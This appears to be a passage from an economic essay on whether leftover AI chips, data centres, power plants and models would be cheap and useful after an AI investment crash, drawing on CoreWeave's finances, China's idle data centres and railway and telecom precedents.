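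Renting out an A100 at $1.38 an hour for 80% of the year brings in about $9,700. Many A100s are newer than the design, but that revenue is still hard to reconcile with a useful life of one to three years. But Kshirsagar is mainly concerned with a bust. He imagines one in 2027 and predicts that two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless". Prices during a shortage can't show whether he is right, because customers who can't get new chips will pay more for old ones.

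In a bust, an old chip stays in use as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Suppose an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity then costs about 11 cents an hour. If space, staff and repairs add another 29 cents, the total is 40 cents. The hourly rent could then fall by 85%, from $2.74 to 40 cents, before the owner would save money by switching the chip off.

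During a boom, companies may scrap chips that still cover this cost. Hood said in late 2025 that Microsoft had been short of space and power for its chips, not of chips. When power is the limit, an old chip takes up capacity that a better one could use to earn more. After a crash, data centers would have spare capacity, so owners could run old chips until they failed or no longer earned enough to cover their electricity. The same chip might therefore stay in use longer in a bust than in a boom, although it would earn much less.

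### How fast old chips fall behind new ones

Old equipment loses value in two ways. Some of it breaks, and new equipment gets better. If a fraction *d* wears out each year and new equipment improves by a fraction *g* a year for the same price, then the old equipment's value compared with new after *t* years is:

((1 − *d*) / (1 + *g*))^*t*

Suppose a company spends $1 million on chips that do 100 units of work. A year later, 5% have failed, and $1 million buys new chips that do 35% more work. The old chips now do 95 units and the new ones do 135, so the old chips are worth 70% as much. If this continues for five years, the old chips will be worth 17% as much as new ones. If railway track wears out at 3% a year and new track improves by 1% a year, the old track will still be worth 82% as much as new track after five years.

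Rents give a rough check on the 35%. The H100 rents for about twice as much as the A100, which Nvidia introduced two years earlier. If the H100 cost 50% more to buy, the improvement per dollar was about 15% a year. The B200 came two years after the H100 and rents for about three and a half times as much. If it also cost 50% more, the improvement was about 52% a year. Both estimates depend heavily on the assumed purchase prices, and the rents for the H100 and B200 come from different measures taken several weeks apart. The table shows what is left after five years at each rate.

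| | Wear per year (*d*) | Improvement per year (*g*) | Value left after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway track | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Chips, improving as from A100 to H100 | 5% | 15% | 39% |
| Chips, at the example's rate | 5% | 35% | 17% |
| Chips, improving as from H100 to B200 | 5% | 52% | 9% |
| Chips, if a crash stops improvement | 5% | 0% | 77% |

The 5% failure rate is an assumption. Doubling it to 10% has little effect while chips are improving quickly, lowering the value left in the example from 17% to 13%. The effect is much larger if improvement stops, with the value left falling from 77% to 59%.

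A crash could make leftover chips last much longer if it cut off the money for developing better ones, but that is a poor reason to welcome a crash. If computing per dollar improved by 35% a year, a dollar would buy four and a half times as much computing after five years. The old chips would keep 77% of their relative value only because that improvement didn't happen.

New equipment could also become cheaper even if nobody improved it. Suppose memory makes up 47% of the cost of new capacity and a crash halves its price. New capacity would then cost nearly a quarter less, so five-year-old chips would be worth 59% as much as new ones of the same price, rather than 77%. A fall in chip makers' profit margins would lower their relative value further. Buyers would benefit from cheaper new equipment, but the leftover equipment would be less of a bargain.

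Better software can raise the output of existing chips. Meta expects to make its Muse AI models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, according to a statement Fitzgerald quotes. Some of that gain may need newer chips, and companies are often optimistic in such forecasts. But if most of it came from software, an older chip could do far more useful work than it did when it was new.

Kshirsagar draws the opposite conclusion, because such software could greatly reduce how much hardware people need. Both effects are possible. If a task needs a tenth as much computing, leftover chips can do ten times as many tasks, but some chips will be idle unless people want that many tasks done. Similarly, better equipment made old fiber cable more useful but also caused most of the fiber glut.

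### Are AI data centers infrastructure?

Carlota Perez sees AI data centers as production capacity, not as infrastructure in her sense. She calls them "the equivalent of very expensive steel plants or hydroelectric plants". She told Transformer that infrastructure matters because it greatly widens access to markets. But companies will sell the data centers' output over the internet, which already reaches the whole world. Perez treats AI as a continuation of the computing revolution rather than a new one.

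Her distinction weakens the case that AI needs a bubble. Unlike the early stretches of a railway network, a data center can serve customers on the day it opens, so investors can see whether it makes money before they build the next one.

It is less informative about whether the leftovers would be useful. Production plants can also outlast their owners and sell their output cheaply. A hydroelectric plant is almost the ideal case, because it is expensive to build, cheap to run and lasts for decades. An AI data center, by contrast, contains a lot of equipment that doesn't last. If a crash left behind a hydroelectric plant whose turbines needed replacing every six years, a new owner would save much less.

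Greenstein objects that these data centers are poorly suited to other uses. AI chips (GPUs) are good at large amounts of arithmetic but inefficient at general computing, and the data centers built around them are a poor choice for storage or backup. Many are also far from cities, because developers went where land and power were cheap. Greenstein points out that a Chicago plant that once printed telephone directories now houses a data center, but finds it much harder to imagine a new use for a data center in the middle of Louisiana. Another expert Transformer consulted suggested that an abandoned data center could be used to mine cryptocurrency.

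Distance matters less if the buildings are still used to serve AI models. A reader commenting on the Transformer article noted that a signal takes about 51 milliseconds to go from San Francisco to New Orleans and back, while ChatGPT took about 530 milliseconds to begin an answer. Most users wouldn't notice the extra delay, although it could matter for live translation or conversation. A remote data center built to train models could therefore also run trained models to answer requests, which is called inference. Its location would rarely rule this out, though its chips and internal network might not be the most efficient for the job.

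Greenstein's argument is strongest if demand for AI collapses, because the specialized equipment would then have few other customers. If people still wanted AI but investors had paid too much to supply it, specialization would be much less of a problem. Railway track has no use except for trains, but it remained valuable after 1845 because people kept traveling.

Even the building may need expensive changes. TrendForce expects the next generations of AI servers to use much more power, increasing demand for liquid cooling and high-voltage power systems. Owners of older data centers may have to replace their cooling and electrical equipment to install these servers. The land, walls and grid connection would remain useful, and the connection might be the most valuable part where a new one takes years to get.

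### Would the power supply last?

Ben Thompson of Stratechery is more hopeful about power than chips, and thinks new power supply could be the boom's most useful legacy. He argues that if the investors who paid for it went bankrupt, cheap electricity could lead to inventions that nobody has tried because power was too expensive.

The argument works best for solar and nuclear power, as Thompson says, because they cost a lot to build and little to fuel. It works less well for natural gas, because a plant's new owner would still have to buy the gas. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*, S&P Global expects gas to supply about half of the increase in American data centers' power demand by 2030. But Microsoft and Google have signed contracts to buy power from nuclear plants whose owners plan to reopen them, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and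 Duane Arnold in Iowa. Once reopened, these plants could serve other customers if the AI companies no longer needed the power.

Electricity infrastructure has remained useful after a crash before. Samuel Insull built a large group of American power companies in the 1920s, and its collapse in 1932 cost investors more than $2 billion. Kshirsagar notes that power plants and transmission lines of that period lasted 40 to 50 years, so factories kept benefiting from them long after the crash. But factories could use the power wherever the grid reached them, while much of the new equipment for AI serves a few very large customers in particular places.

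Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School told the Bulletin that much of the local power infrastructure would probably be unnecessary if many data centers closed. He thinks new power plants could serve other customers if there was enough demand, but long-distance transmission lines would be the most useful because they help under many different future conditions. This resembles the fiber glut in reverse, because the surplus would include local lines and transformers built for data centers that no longer needed them.

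American utilities plan to invest about $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030. Much of this is for data centers, but some would be needed anyway, so only part of it could be left over from the AI boom.

It is also less clear that users would get this power cheaply. Regulators usually let a utility recover its costs from its customers, so the loss may fall on households and businesses instead of investors. Suppose a utility must recover $500 million a year for plants and lines, and a data center pays $100 million of it. If the data center closes and regulators don't make the utility's shareholders absorb the loss, the other customers' payments rise by 25%, from $400 million to $500 million. They would have more power available but pay more for it, whereas fiber prices fell after the telecom crash.

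Nearly 30 states have proposed or approved special electricity rates for very large customers, and some utilities and regulators want data centers to pay exit fees if they leave before their contracts end. These fees would shift more of the loss to the companies that caused it, but they work only if the company can still pay, which is most doubtful in a crash. Who owes the money and who would own the assets afterwards matter as much here as how long the equipment lasts.

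### Chip factories

Thompson also expects chip factories to outlast a crash. TSMC and Samsung are building them in the United States, and the American government has bought a stake in Intel. Thompson had worried for years about America's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips, and he thinks the AI boom has brought money and attention to a problem that might otherwise have gone unsolved.

The United States would have had a security reason to build some of these chip factories even without an AI boom, so not all of them can be credited to the boom. But the boom gives their owners many more orders, and the factories are more flexible than a data center full of AI chips because they can make chips for other purposes if AI companies stop buying.

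Memory factories are probably the clearest example. Makers now reserve much of their limited capacity for servers. Evertiq reports that TrendForce expects the supply of server memory, including the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, to grow by 27% in 2027 as new factories increase production and existing ones adopt better processes. If AI demand collapsed, makers could switch some of that capacity to memory for phones and personal computers, and its price could fall a long way. Users outside AI would then benefit even if nobody bought the AI chips.

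But falling prices would also make the next factory harder to justify. Factories, like leftover chips, stay up to date longer if nobody can afford to build better ones, so the cheap capacity could last for years partly because progress had slowed.

### Models, software and people

Some of what the boom produces needs no equipment to survive. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable chips can run the model, and the developer can't take back the copies, even if it later goes bankrupt. Kshirsagar suggests that the boom's real leftover could be the research behind such open-weight models, which would let other people innovate after a crash. He thinks regulators would need to support it, for instance by giving the public access to computing.

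A file doesn't wear out, so *d* is zero for published weights, but they can still become obsolete. Thompson says leading models often keep their lead for weeks rather than years. If a crash slowed the development of new models, the last ones released before it would stay competitive for longer. Users would still have to pay for chips and electricity to run the models, so cheap leftover capacity and free weights are worth more together than separately.

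People can already run published weights without a crash, though, and a bankruptcy doesn't make copying a file any cheaper. A crash might even reduce the supply of new published weights, because a developer short of money may have to charge for its best models instead of giving them away. Weights that a company has kept private could go to a buyer along with its other assets, or they could disappear if nobody thought they were worth the cost of running.

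The methods behind the models are harder to lose. Thompson points out that innovations in AI don't stay secret for long, and that many companies in Silicon Valley and China are working on the same problems. A software improvement that several companies have learned would survive the failure of any one of them. Methods can also outlast a generation of hardware, so they could remain useful longer than most of what the capex buys.

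The boom is also paying for research that cautious investors might have refused to fund. Thompson cites Substrate, a startup trying to develop a new machine for printing circuits on chips, and Extropic, which has announced a chip that works with probabilities instead of ones and zeros. He doesn't know whether either will succeed. Later companies can use what they learn if they find something that works before the money runs out, but an unfinished chip design may leave behind very little if a crash comes first.

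Trained people would remain too, though their skills could become outdated, as happened to some French workers after the telecom boom. People who know how to train models or run large data centers might find similar work after an AI crash, but skills tied to one generation of chips or software could lose value almost as fast as the chips.

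## Who would own the leftover capacity, and would it be cheap?

After a crash, whoever owned the AI data centers would set the price of using them. Leftover capacity becomes cheap for new users if its owners have to sell, new owners can afford to buy it and keep it running, and those new owners compete for customers.

Debt is the usual reason for a forced sale. A company that owes interest every quarter may be unable to wait for prices to recover, while one with profits from other businesses can wait for years. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992) why forced sales can be so cheap. The companies that could make the best use of a specialized asset are usually in the same industry as the seller, so the slump that ruins the seller leaves them short of money too. The asset then goes to an outsider, who pays little because they can't get as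 much out of it. A very low price can therefore be a sign that the new owner can't make the best use of the asset.

After an AI crash, some of the best-qualified buyers would probably still have money. Amazon, Google and Microsoft know how to run data centers and earn large profits from other businesses. If they bought failed rivals' assets, the equipment would go to experts, but it would probably sell for more than if only outsiders could bid. It would also go to companies that already own much of the industry's capacity.

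Even a buyer who gets a data center for a tenth of its cost has no reason to charge less unless competitors do. The same capacity can rent for more with two owners than with ten, because a large owner can earn more by switching some of it off. Suppose there are 100 units of AI capacity, each costing 40 cents an hour to run. If all of them are running, each rents for $1 an hour, and every unit switched off raises that rent by 5 cents. A company with 60 units earns $36 an hour after running costs if it runs them all, but $64 if it switches off 20, because the other 40 then rent for $2 each. A company with 10 units earns $6 if it runs them all and $5.60 if it switches off two, so it keeps them all running.

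A large owner can also use spare capacity itself, for example to train its own models. Its customers may get better products, but that capacity is not available to new companies looking for cheap computing. Lenders who took over fiber from bankrupt carriers, by contrast, often had little use for it.

### From mining coins to renting chips

CoreWeave, the company best known for renting out AI chips, grew out of an earlier boom in cryptocurrency. It began in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto and mined Ethereum in a data center in Secaucus, New Jersey, according to The Next Platform's *CoreWeave's 250,000-Strong GPU Fleet Undercuts The Big Clouds*. Miners run computers that process a currency's transactions and earn new coins in return. In September 2022, Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need miners, so the graphics chips people had bought to mine it lost their original use.

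CoreWeave had already started renting out chips for AI, The Block reports, and after the switch it concentrated on that business. The timing was lucky, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. CoreWeave's revenue was only $15.8 million in 2022, but it reached $229 million the next year and $1.92 billion the year after that, according to its prospectus, as reported in TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Reports $1.9B AI Revenue in IPO with 62% Margin* (2025).

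Leftover mining chips can explain only a small part of this growth. Fortune (2025) reports that CoreWeave had raised $12.9 billion of debt secured on its assets by the end of 2024, and money on that scale pays for new equipment. Mining probably helped more by leaving behind a company that knew how to run large numbers of graphics chips.

Bitcoin miners were in a different position because their chips can only mine, but they also had land, buildings and grid connections. Core Scientific, one of the largest, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, came out of it in January 2024, and began converting its sites for CoreWeave later that year. By March 2025 the two companies had a 12-year contract worth $10.2 billion, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025). It covered about 590 megawatts of computing equipment, so CoreWeave had agreed to pay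 around $1.4 million a year per megawatt, excluding the cost of chips.

In July 2025 CoreWeave offered about $9 billion in shares for Core Scientific, which had about 1.3 gigawatts of power, or roughly $7 million per megawatt. *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific provides an AI road map* (Weiss, 2025) presented the deal as a model for other struggling miners. Core Scientific's shareholders voted it down that October, presumably because many of them thought the sites were worth more.

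The Bitcoin mining sites are an example of leftover infrastructure that was soon put to a more valuable use, but they weren't cheap. Core Scientific kept most of its sites through its bankruptcy and could mine Bitcoin on them while it looked for better customers. When AI companies began competing for power, the gain went to those who already owned the grid connections.

AI companies benefited mainly by getting capacity sooner. The neocloud Nscale planned a data center in Loughton, England, where the grid is unlikely to deliver power until the 2030s, according to press reports collected by Parekh (2026) in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. A mining site with a working grid connection avoids such a wait, but it needs new cooling and networking equipment before it can hold AI servers.

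### Idle data centers in China

China had a glut of AI data centers while American companies were still short of chips. Caiwei Chen reported in MIT Technology Review that companies and local governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 (*China built hundreds of AI data centers to catch the AI boom*, 2025). Chinese news outlets estimated that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused.

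Many of the builders had little experience with AI. They chose inland regions where land and power were cheap, and designed the data centers for training large models. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download, and fewer companies saw a reason to train their own. Demand moved toward inference, which customers preferred to run in data centers near large cities. Some investors also seem to have cared more about government subsidies and cheap electricity than about finding customers.

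In China, a server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips had cost as much as 180,000 yuan a month to rent. Chen reported a price of about 75,000 yuan, which is 58% lower and equals about $1.80 an hour for each chip. But the glut may not have been the main cause, because rents fell about as much in the United States, which had no comparable stock of idle data centers. An index of H100 rents there fell by about 57% between late 2023 and October 2025, according to *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026).

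Low prices didn't fill the Chinese data centers. One in Zhengzhou struggled to attract local technology companies even after giving them vouchers for free computing. Other owners left their equipment switched off. Once a data center is open, its owner pays for much of the cooling and staff however many customers it has, so opening with only a few can lose more money than staying closed.

Many of the owners were also backed by local governments, so they were under less pressure to sell than a company whose lenders wanted quick repayment. Reuters reported in July 2025 that these data centers were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and that China's central government was planning a national network to sell the rest. Pooling computing capacity is harder than pooling electricity, because the data centers use different chips and software written for Nvidia's chips may need changes to run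 on Huawei's.

The Chinese case gives reason to doubt the subsidy argument, because the fourth link failed even when computing was free. It may be less relevant to a crash in the United States, where many of the data centers belong to experienced companies with customers waiting.

### Who owns AI capacity now

The hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies, are the least likely to have to sell. Their advertising, software and cloud businesses were profitable before the AI boom, and profits from those businesses still fund much of their AI spending, though no longer all of it. Goswami cites a projection that their capital spending in 2025 and 2026 would take 94% of the cash left after dividends and share buybacks.

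They are borrowing much more as a result. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about two-fifths of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend this year, though the Bank's estimate may include other companies. The Bank puts the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

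Off-balance-sheet commitments are promises that don't appear as debt in a company's accounts. For example, a hyperscaler and investors might set up a separate company that borrows to build a data center. The hyperscaler signs a lease and may guarantee part of the loan. If demand for AI falls, the hyperscaler still has to pay, so the lenders don't need to sell the building. But if the lease is short and there is no guarantee, the lenders could end up with a data center that has no tenant. Whether the building is available cheaply after a crash could therefore depend on a contract that outsiders may never see.

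A hyperscaler that regretted its spending could stop buying chips, record a loss and keep everything it had bought. That would hurt its shareholders and suppliers without putting any cheap capacity on the market.

AI labs rent much of their computing capacity. Goswami reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft alone. If investors stopped funding a lab, it would have fewer chips to sell than the size of such deals suggests, because the chips it rents belong to other companies. Those companies would have to find new customers or cut the rent.

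The totals include some contracts that are not fully firm. Parekh reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can leave its $45 billion deal with Nscale if a large project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000.

Neoclouds and the developers who build their data centers are the most likely to be forced to sell. CoreWeave had about $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). In the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest, about four times its operating income of $207 million. Its customers had signed contracts for another $132.5 billion of services, but CoreWeave can collect most of that money only after it builds the capacity.

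CoreWeave also leases data centers for 15 years or more but sells the computing on shorter contracts, often around four years. If a customer leaves after four years, CoreWeave's chips will be worth much less, and it will still owe at least 11 more years of rent on the building. This works well while AI computing is scarce, but in a glut CoreWeave would have to accept whatever price it could get.

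When a neocloud fails, its chips may be separated from the building that houses them. American bankruptcy law lets a company give up a lease, so the landlord could get back the building and its power connection while lenders take the chips. Neither is worth much without the other, so a buyer would have to make a deal with both the landlord and the lenders or move the chips somewhere else. The chips would become more outdated with each month of negotiation.

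### The financing strains of autumn 2026

Lenders became more cautious about AI in autumn 2026. Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. A single month's total can be unusually high or low, but other signs of strain followed.

On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell by about 15.5% and the yield on its bonds rose above 15%, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). One of those bonds, issued in April, pays $9.75 a year for each $100 borrowed, and investors were now buying that $100 of debt for $81. The annual payment alone was a 12% return, and a buyer would also gain $19 if CoreWeave repaid the full amount. CoreWeave's payments on the old bond stayed the same, but investors would have wanted a similar yield on a new one.

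龙 reports in *CoreWeave暴跌15%，AI算力生意遭遇融资考验* that insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 8.8% of the insured debt a year, up from 5.5% at the end of June. Under the usual assumption that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, that price implies a nearly 15% chance of default each year, or a little over 50% within five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance want a profit for taking the risk.

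CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of company. Phillips and Peck found no single clear cause for the fall, though a surprisingly high inflation figure had pushed up interest rates that morning. But the analyst Gil Luria saw a deeper problem. He argued that if CoreWeave borrows at 9% and can earn at most 5% on what it builds, it destroys value by growing. At those rates, each extra $1 billion of data centers would lose at least $40 million a year.

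Other companies were under strain too. 鲍 reports in *"股债双杀"的CoreWeave* that bonds from several data center developers fell to their lowest prices since they were issued, and a $5 billion loan to an AI cloud startup carried a yield of over 11%. SB Energy, a developer majority-owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank, put its stock market listing on hold. According to Parekh, SB Energy needs $174 billion to fulfill its contracts and hasn't yet completed a data center. The neocloud Nebius had raised perhaps a fifth of the $250 billion it needs for its planned sites.

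Parekh cites a count of at least 47 large American data center projects that developers had delayed or withdrawn, or that authorities had blocked, in 2026. Besides money, the obstacles included trouble getting power and local opposition. Unbuilt projects leave nothing for later users, so tighter lending now would mean less leftover capacity after a crash, though it might also make the crash smaller.

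By November CoreWeave had raised its revenue forecast and said it didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt from its parent company through 2027 at the yields investors wanted. Instead it planned a loan secured on customer contracts, at an expected interest rate of 7% to 7.5%. It also expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the next three months. Customers had already paid $2.1 billion in advance in the third quarter, more than the cash its operations produced, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

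These arrangements affect who would get the leftover capacity. Lenders with a claim on particular chips or contracts usually get paid before unsecured bondholders. Customers who have paid in advance have a strong reason to keep the data centers running, and the largest, such as Microsoft and Meta, could afford to take them over.

On November 26 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. In circular financing, a supplier funds its own customer. In September 2025, for instance, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which agreed to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. If OpenAI's business disappointed investors, Nvidia could lose both chip orders and money on its investment.

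The Bank warned about what would happen if investors lowered their expectations of future AI revenue, but it did not predict a crash. It noted that AI investment had supported global growth and that spillovers between markets had so far been limited. Even without a crash, the boom's large demand for money may already be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make borrowing more expensive for others.

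By early December the strain had mostly led to expensive loans and delayed projects. There had been no wave of forced sales like the one after the telecom boom, so nobody yet knows what a large AI data center would sell for in a bankruptcy.

### Who would buy a failed neocloud?

A failing neocloud's equipment would probably keep running for at least some of its customers. Kulp (2026), in *What happens if your neocloud fails?*, quotes an expert who expects the assets to be sold or to come under new control, probably with a new price for customers. That price might be higher if the buyer took over during a shortage.

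Lenders could also take over data centers and rent out the chips. The lenders behind a $5 billion loan to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have the right to take over its Colossus data center near Memphis if xAI defaults. McNulty (2026) writes in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that they could then rent out its 200,000 chips until they got their money back. This would be one of the better outcomes for new users, because a lender that owned no other chips would gain little by leaving some idle to keep rental prices high, and would probably want steady income quickly.

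But McNulty doubts that lenders know what they would be getting. AI chips in large data centers fail at about 9% a year, and keeping thousands of them working together takes people who know that particular system. If those people leave during the bankruptcy, the same chips will do less work. Suppose 20,000 chips rent for $1 an hour each and cost 40 cents an hour each to run. At full use, the owner earns $12,000 an hour after running costs. If breakdowns leave only 60% of the chips available to customers while the running costs stay the same, the owner earns $4,000 an hour, a third as much, even though nearly all the hardware is still there.

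Feeley expects the lasting value to be in sites that already have power. He thinks companies with strong credit and their own power supply will buy these sites at a discount. Elon Musk made a similar prediction in October, when he wrote that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding AI data center companies without substantial other income. His company SpaceX, which has income from rockets and satellites, had just borrowed $40 billion for chips. Musk would benefit if rivals sold cheaply, but SpaceX's loan supports his point.

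Nandlall (2026) suggests in *What will an AI crash look like?* that utilities and infrastructure funds might also get cheap assets. They would be better owners for new users, because most don't develop AI models and would need tenants. A fund that paid a fifth of a building's original cost could accept a much lower rent. But its tenant would still have to pay for chips, which account for more of the cost than the building does.

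Transformer suggests that AI companies rich enough to survive the crash might also buy computing capacity for "cents on the dollar". Other people would benefit only if those companies then offered better or cheaper products. An AI crash could help the strongest existing companies, which would have the cash to buy, rather than the newcomers that cheap infrastructure helps in the usual subsidy argument.

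### Could AI owners keep their customers' gains?

Kshirsagar argues that even a thriving AI industry might spread its benefits less widely than earlier infrastructure did. Railroads, electric utilities and telecom carriers ended up with few owners after their crashes, but most of the gains still went to their customers. He gives three reasons:

- **Price.** They charged for tonnage, electricity or bandwidth, and couldn't take a share of what customers earned with it. Regulators eventually limited what railroads and utilities could charge.
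- **Information.** A utility knew how much electricity a factory used, but not which of its products were succeeding.
- **Competition with customers.** A railroad would have found it hard to run farms, and most telecom carriers failed to build successful internet businesses.

Kshirsagar thinks AI removes all three limits. No regulator caps the price of AI services, so suppliers can charge more as their customers' products grow. They can see from usage which products are succeeding. They can also build competing products, since Microsoft and Google already sell office software to the businesses that buy their AI.

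He also distinguishes AI from ordinary cloud computing. Netflix ran its own software on the servers it rented from Amazon, so Amazon supplied only the computing. A company that builds a legal assistant on someone else's AI model relies on that model for much of the reasoning its customers pay for. The supplier is therefore in a stronger position to raise its price or offer its own legal assistant.

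If this is right, it could also make a crash less likely. Earlier builders went bankrupt partly because they couldn't collect enough from the people who benefited. AI companies that could collect more might recover their spending, but then there would be no cheap leftover capacity and customers would get less of the gain.

The pricing part of the argument is the weakest. AI companies usually charge for use, as electricity suppliers do, with a price per token (a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long). Suppose a monopoly supplier has one customer who would gain $20,000 a month from its service and 20 who would each gain $1,500, and all of them use the same number of tokens. If the supplier must charge everyone the same, it earns $20,000 a month by charging $20,000 and $31,500 by charging $1,500. It chooses the lower price, and the first customer keeps a gain of $18,500. To take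 more of that gain, the supplier would need to charge customers different prices. Private contracts with large businesses make this possible, so Kshirsagar is right to worry that outsiders can't see the terms.

The history also suggests that regulation mattered less than he thinks. He dates effective regulation of American railroads to nearly two decades after the law of 1887. But Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated that in 1890, well before then, railroads kept only 7% of their social return. They kept this little even though they charged more per ton for valuable goods than for cheap ones, which is a way of taking a share of what the customer earns. This was probably because rival lines limited their prices on many routes and because much of the benefit came from trade between their customers. Long-distance bandwidth became cheap mainly because carriers had too much of it and competed.

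His points about information and competition are stronger, but he describes what AI companies could do and gives no example of one using data on a customer's AI usage to copy that customer's product. Software companies have often copied successful products built on their platforms without such data. A startup may also hesitate to build a product its supplier could copy, and nobody would see the products that went unbuilt as a result.

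### Rivals, open weights and falling prices

Customers are best protected when they can switch suppliers. Kshirsagar describes an industry of closed partnerships, with OpenAI tied to Microsoft and Anthropic to Amazon. By autumn 2026 these ties were looser. OpenAI was also getting or planning to get computing from CoreWeave, Oracle and SB Energy, and Anthropic had its contract with Nscale. Microsoft was renting from CoreWeave too. A lab with several suppliers is harder for any one of them to control. But these suppliers compete to sell computing to labs, and a business that buys a finished AI model may still have only a few good choices.

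Open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run, give those businesses another option. Goswami reports that they perform nearly as well as the leading models and cost a fraction as much to train, and the Bank of England notes that they could also be cheaper to run. Suppose an open model does a task for 2 cents, and a private model makes fewer mistakes, saving the customer 3 cents in corrections. The private model's owner can then charge at most 5 cents, even if the task is worth $1 to the customer.

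An open model also helps with Kshirsagar's second and third concerns. A company that runs one on rented chips doesn't have to send its customers' requests to a model developer, so the developer can't learn from those requests or cut off the company's access. This protection depends on whether somebody keeps publishing good models and whether companies have a choice of places to run them. If three companies owned nearly all the chips, they could charge more for computing and collect the profit there instead.

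Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. This roughly 280-fold fall happened during a boom, without bankruptcies to make capacity cheap, and was much faster than the fall in bandwidth prices after the telecom crash.

But the comparison holds quality fixed, and many customers want the newest model, whose price may not fall at all. Suppliers' profit margins can also rise while prices fall. If a supplier's cost falls from $10 to 3 cents while its price falls from $20 to 7 cents, its margin rises from 50% to 57%. The price data are good evidence that customers share in the gains from better chips and software, but they don't show how large that share is.

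A crash could weaken some of this competition. The Next Platform found CoreWeave undercutting the large cloud companies on price in 2025, but neoclouds like CoreWeave rely on debt much more than those companies do. If the neoclouds failed and the large cloud companies bought their data centers, the chips would keep running, but customers would have fewer places to rent them. New users would do better if several independent owners bought the data centers, even if those owners paid more for them.

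## Would frontier AI advance faster or slower after a crash?

A crash would leave existing AI chips in place and probably make them cheaper to rent. But frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, has improved partly because companies use far more computing power every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A crash would slow this growth, and cheaper chips would make up for only part of the loss.

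### The stock of computing power and its growth

The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Suppose it would have kept tripling every year, but a crash stops all growth for two years. At the end of those two years, the stock would be a ninth of what it would have been without the crash.

If the crash halves the rental price, a surviving lab gets only twice as much computing power for the same money. To get nine times as much, it would need rents to fall by 89%. The price of a link between Los Angeles and New York fell that far between 2000 and 2002. But AI chips cost more to run than such a link, so the owner of an H100 would switch it off after a fall of about 85%.

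A lab could also take over chips that other companies no longer want, because the leading labs use only part of the world's AI computing power. But a lab that uses 10% of today's total would need 90% of it to match what it would have had if its computing power had tripled each year for two more years.

The answer can reverse if the comparison is with no boom. In this table, a boom triples the stock every year for three years and then stops, while cautious investors would have doubled it every year.

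| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued boom | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 | 243 |
| Boom, then crash | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No boom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The boom and crash leave more computing power than cautious investment would have until the fifth year, or until the ninth if cautious investors would have added only 50% a year. Researchers would also have had several years to learn from experiments that needed the extra computing power.

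### Would growth really stop?

A complete standstill is an extreme assumption, because the stock of chips grows as long as companies buy more than they retire. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. The next table assumes that this rate continues, that spending on chips changes immediately after a year in which the stock tripled, and that no chips wear out.

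| Spending on new chips after the crash | Stock after two years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Enough to keep tripling the stock | 9 times |
| Stays flat | 3.5 times |
| Falls by 60% | 2 times |
| Stops | No change |

American telecom companies cut their capital spending by about 60% between 2000 and 2002. If capital spending on AI fell as much, the world's AI computing power would still double in two years, but it would be less than a quarter of what a continued boom would have provided.

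The cut might also take a while to have an effect. The writer Benjamin Todd argues that past investment has "baked in" much of the coming growth, so a fall in spending might not slow AI until a couple of years later. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build. Leicht writes in *Bubble Politics* that the funding for the next few years of construction is mostly committed.

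Commitments help only if the companies that made them can still pay. Britain's railway companies kept building after 1845, but the Northern Pacific ran out of money with less than a third of its track laid. Todd has become less confident that share prices could crash without a large fall in AI investment, because more of the money now comes from debt. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending at five hyperscalers was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

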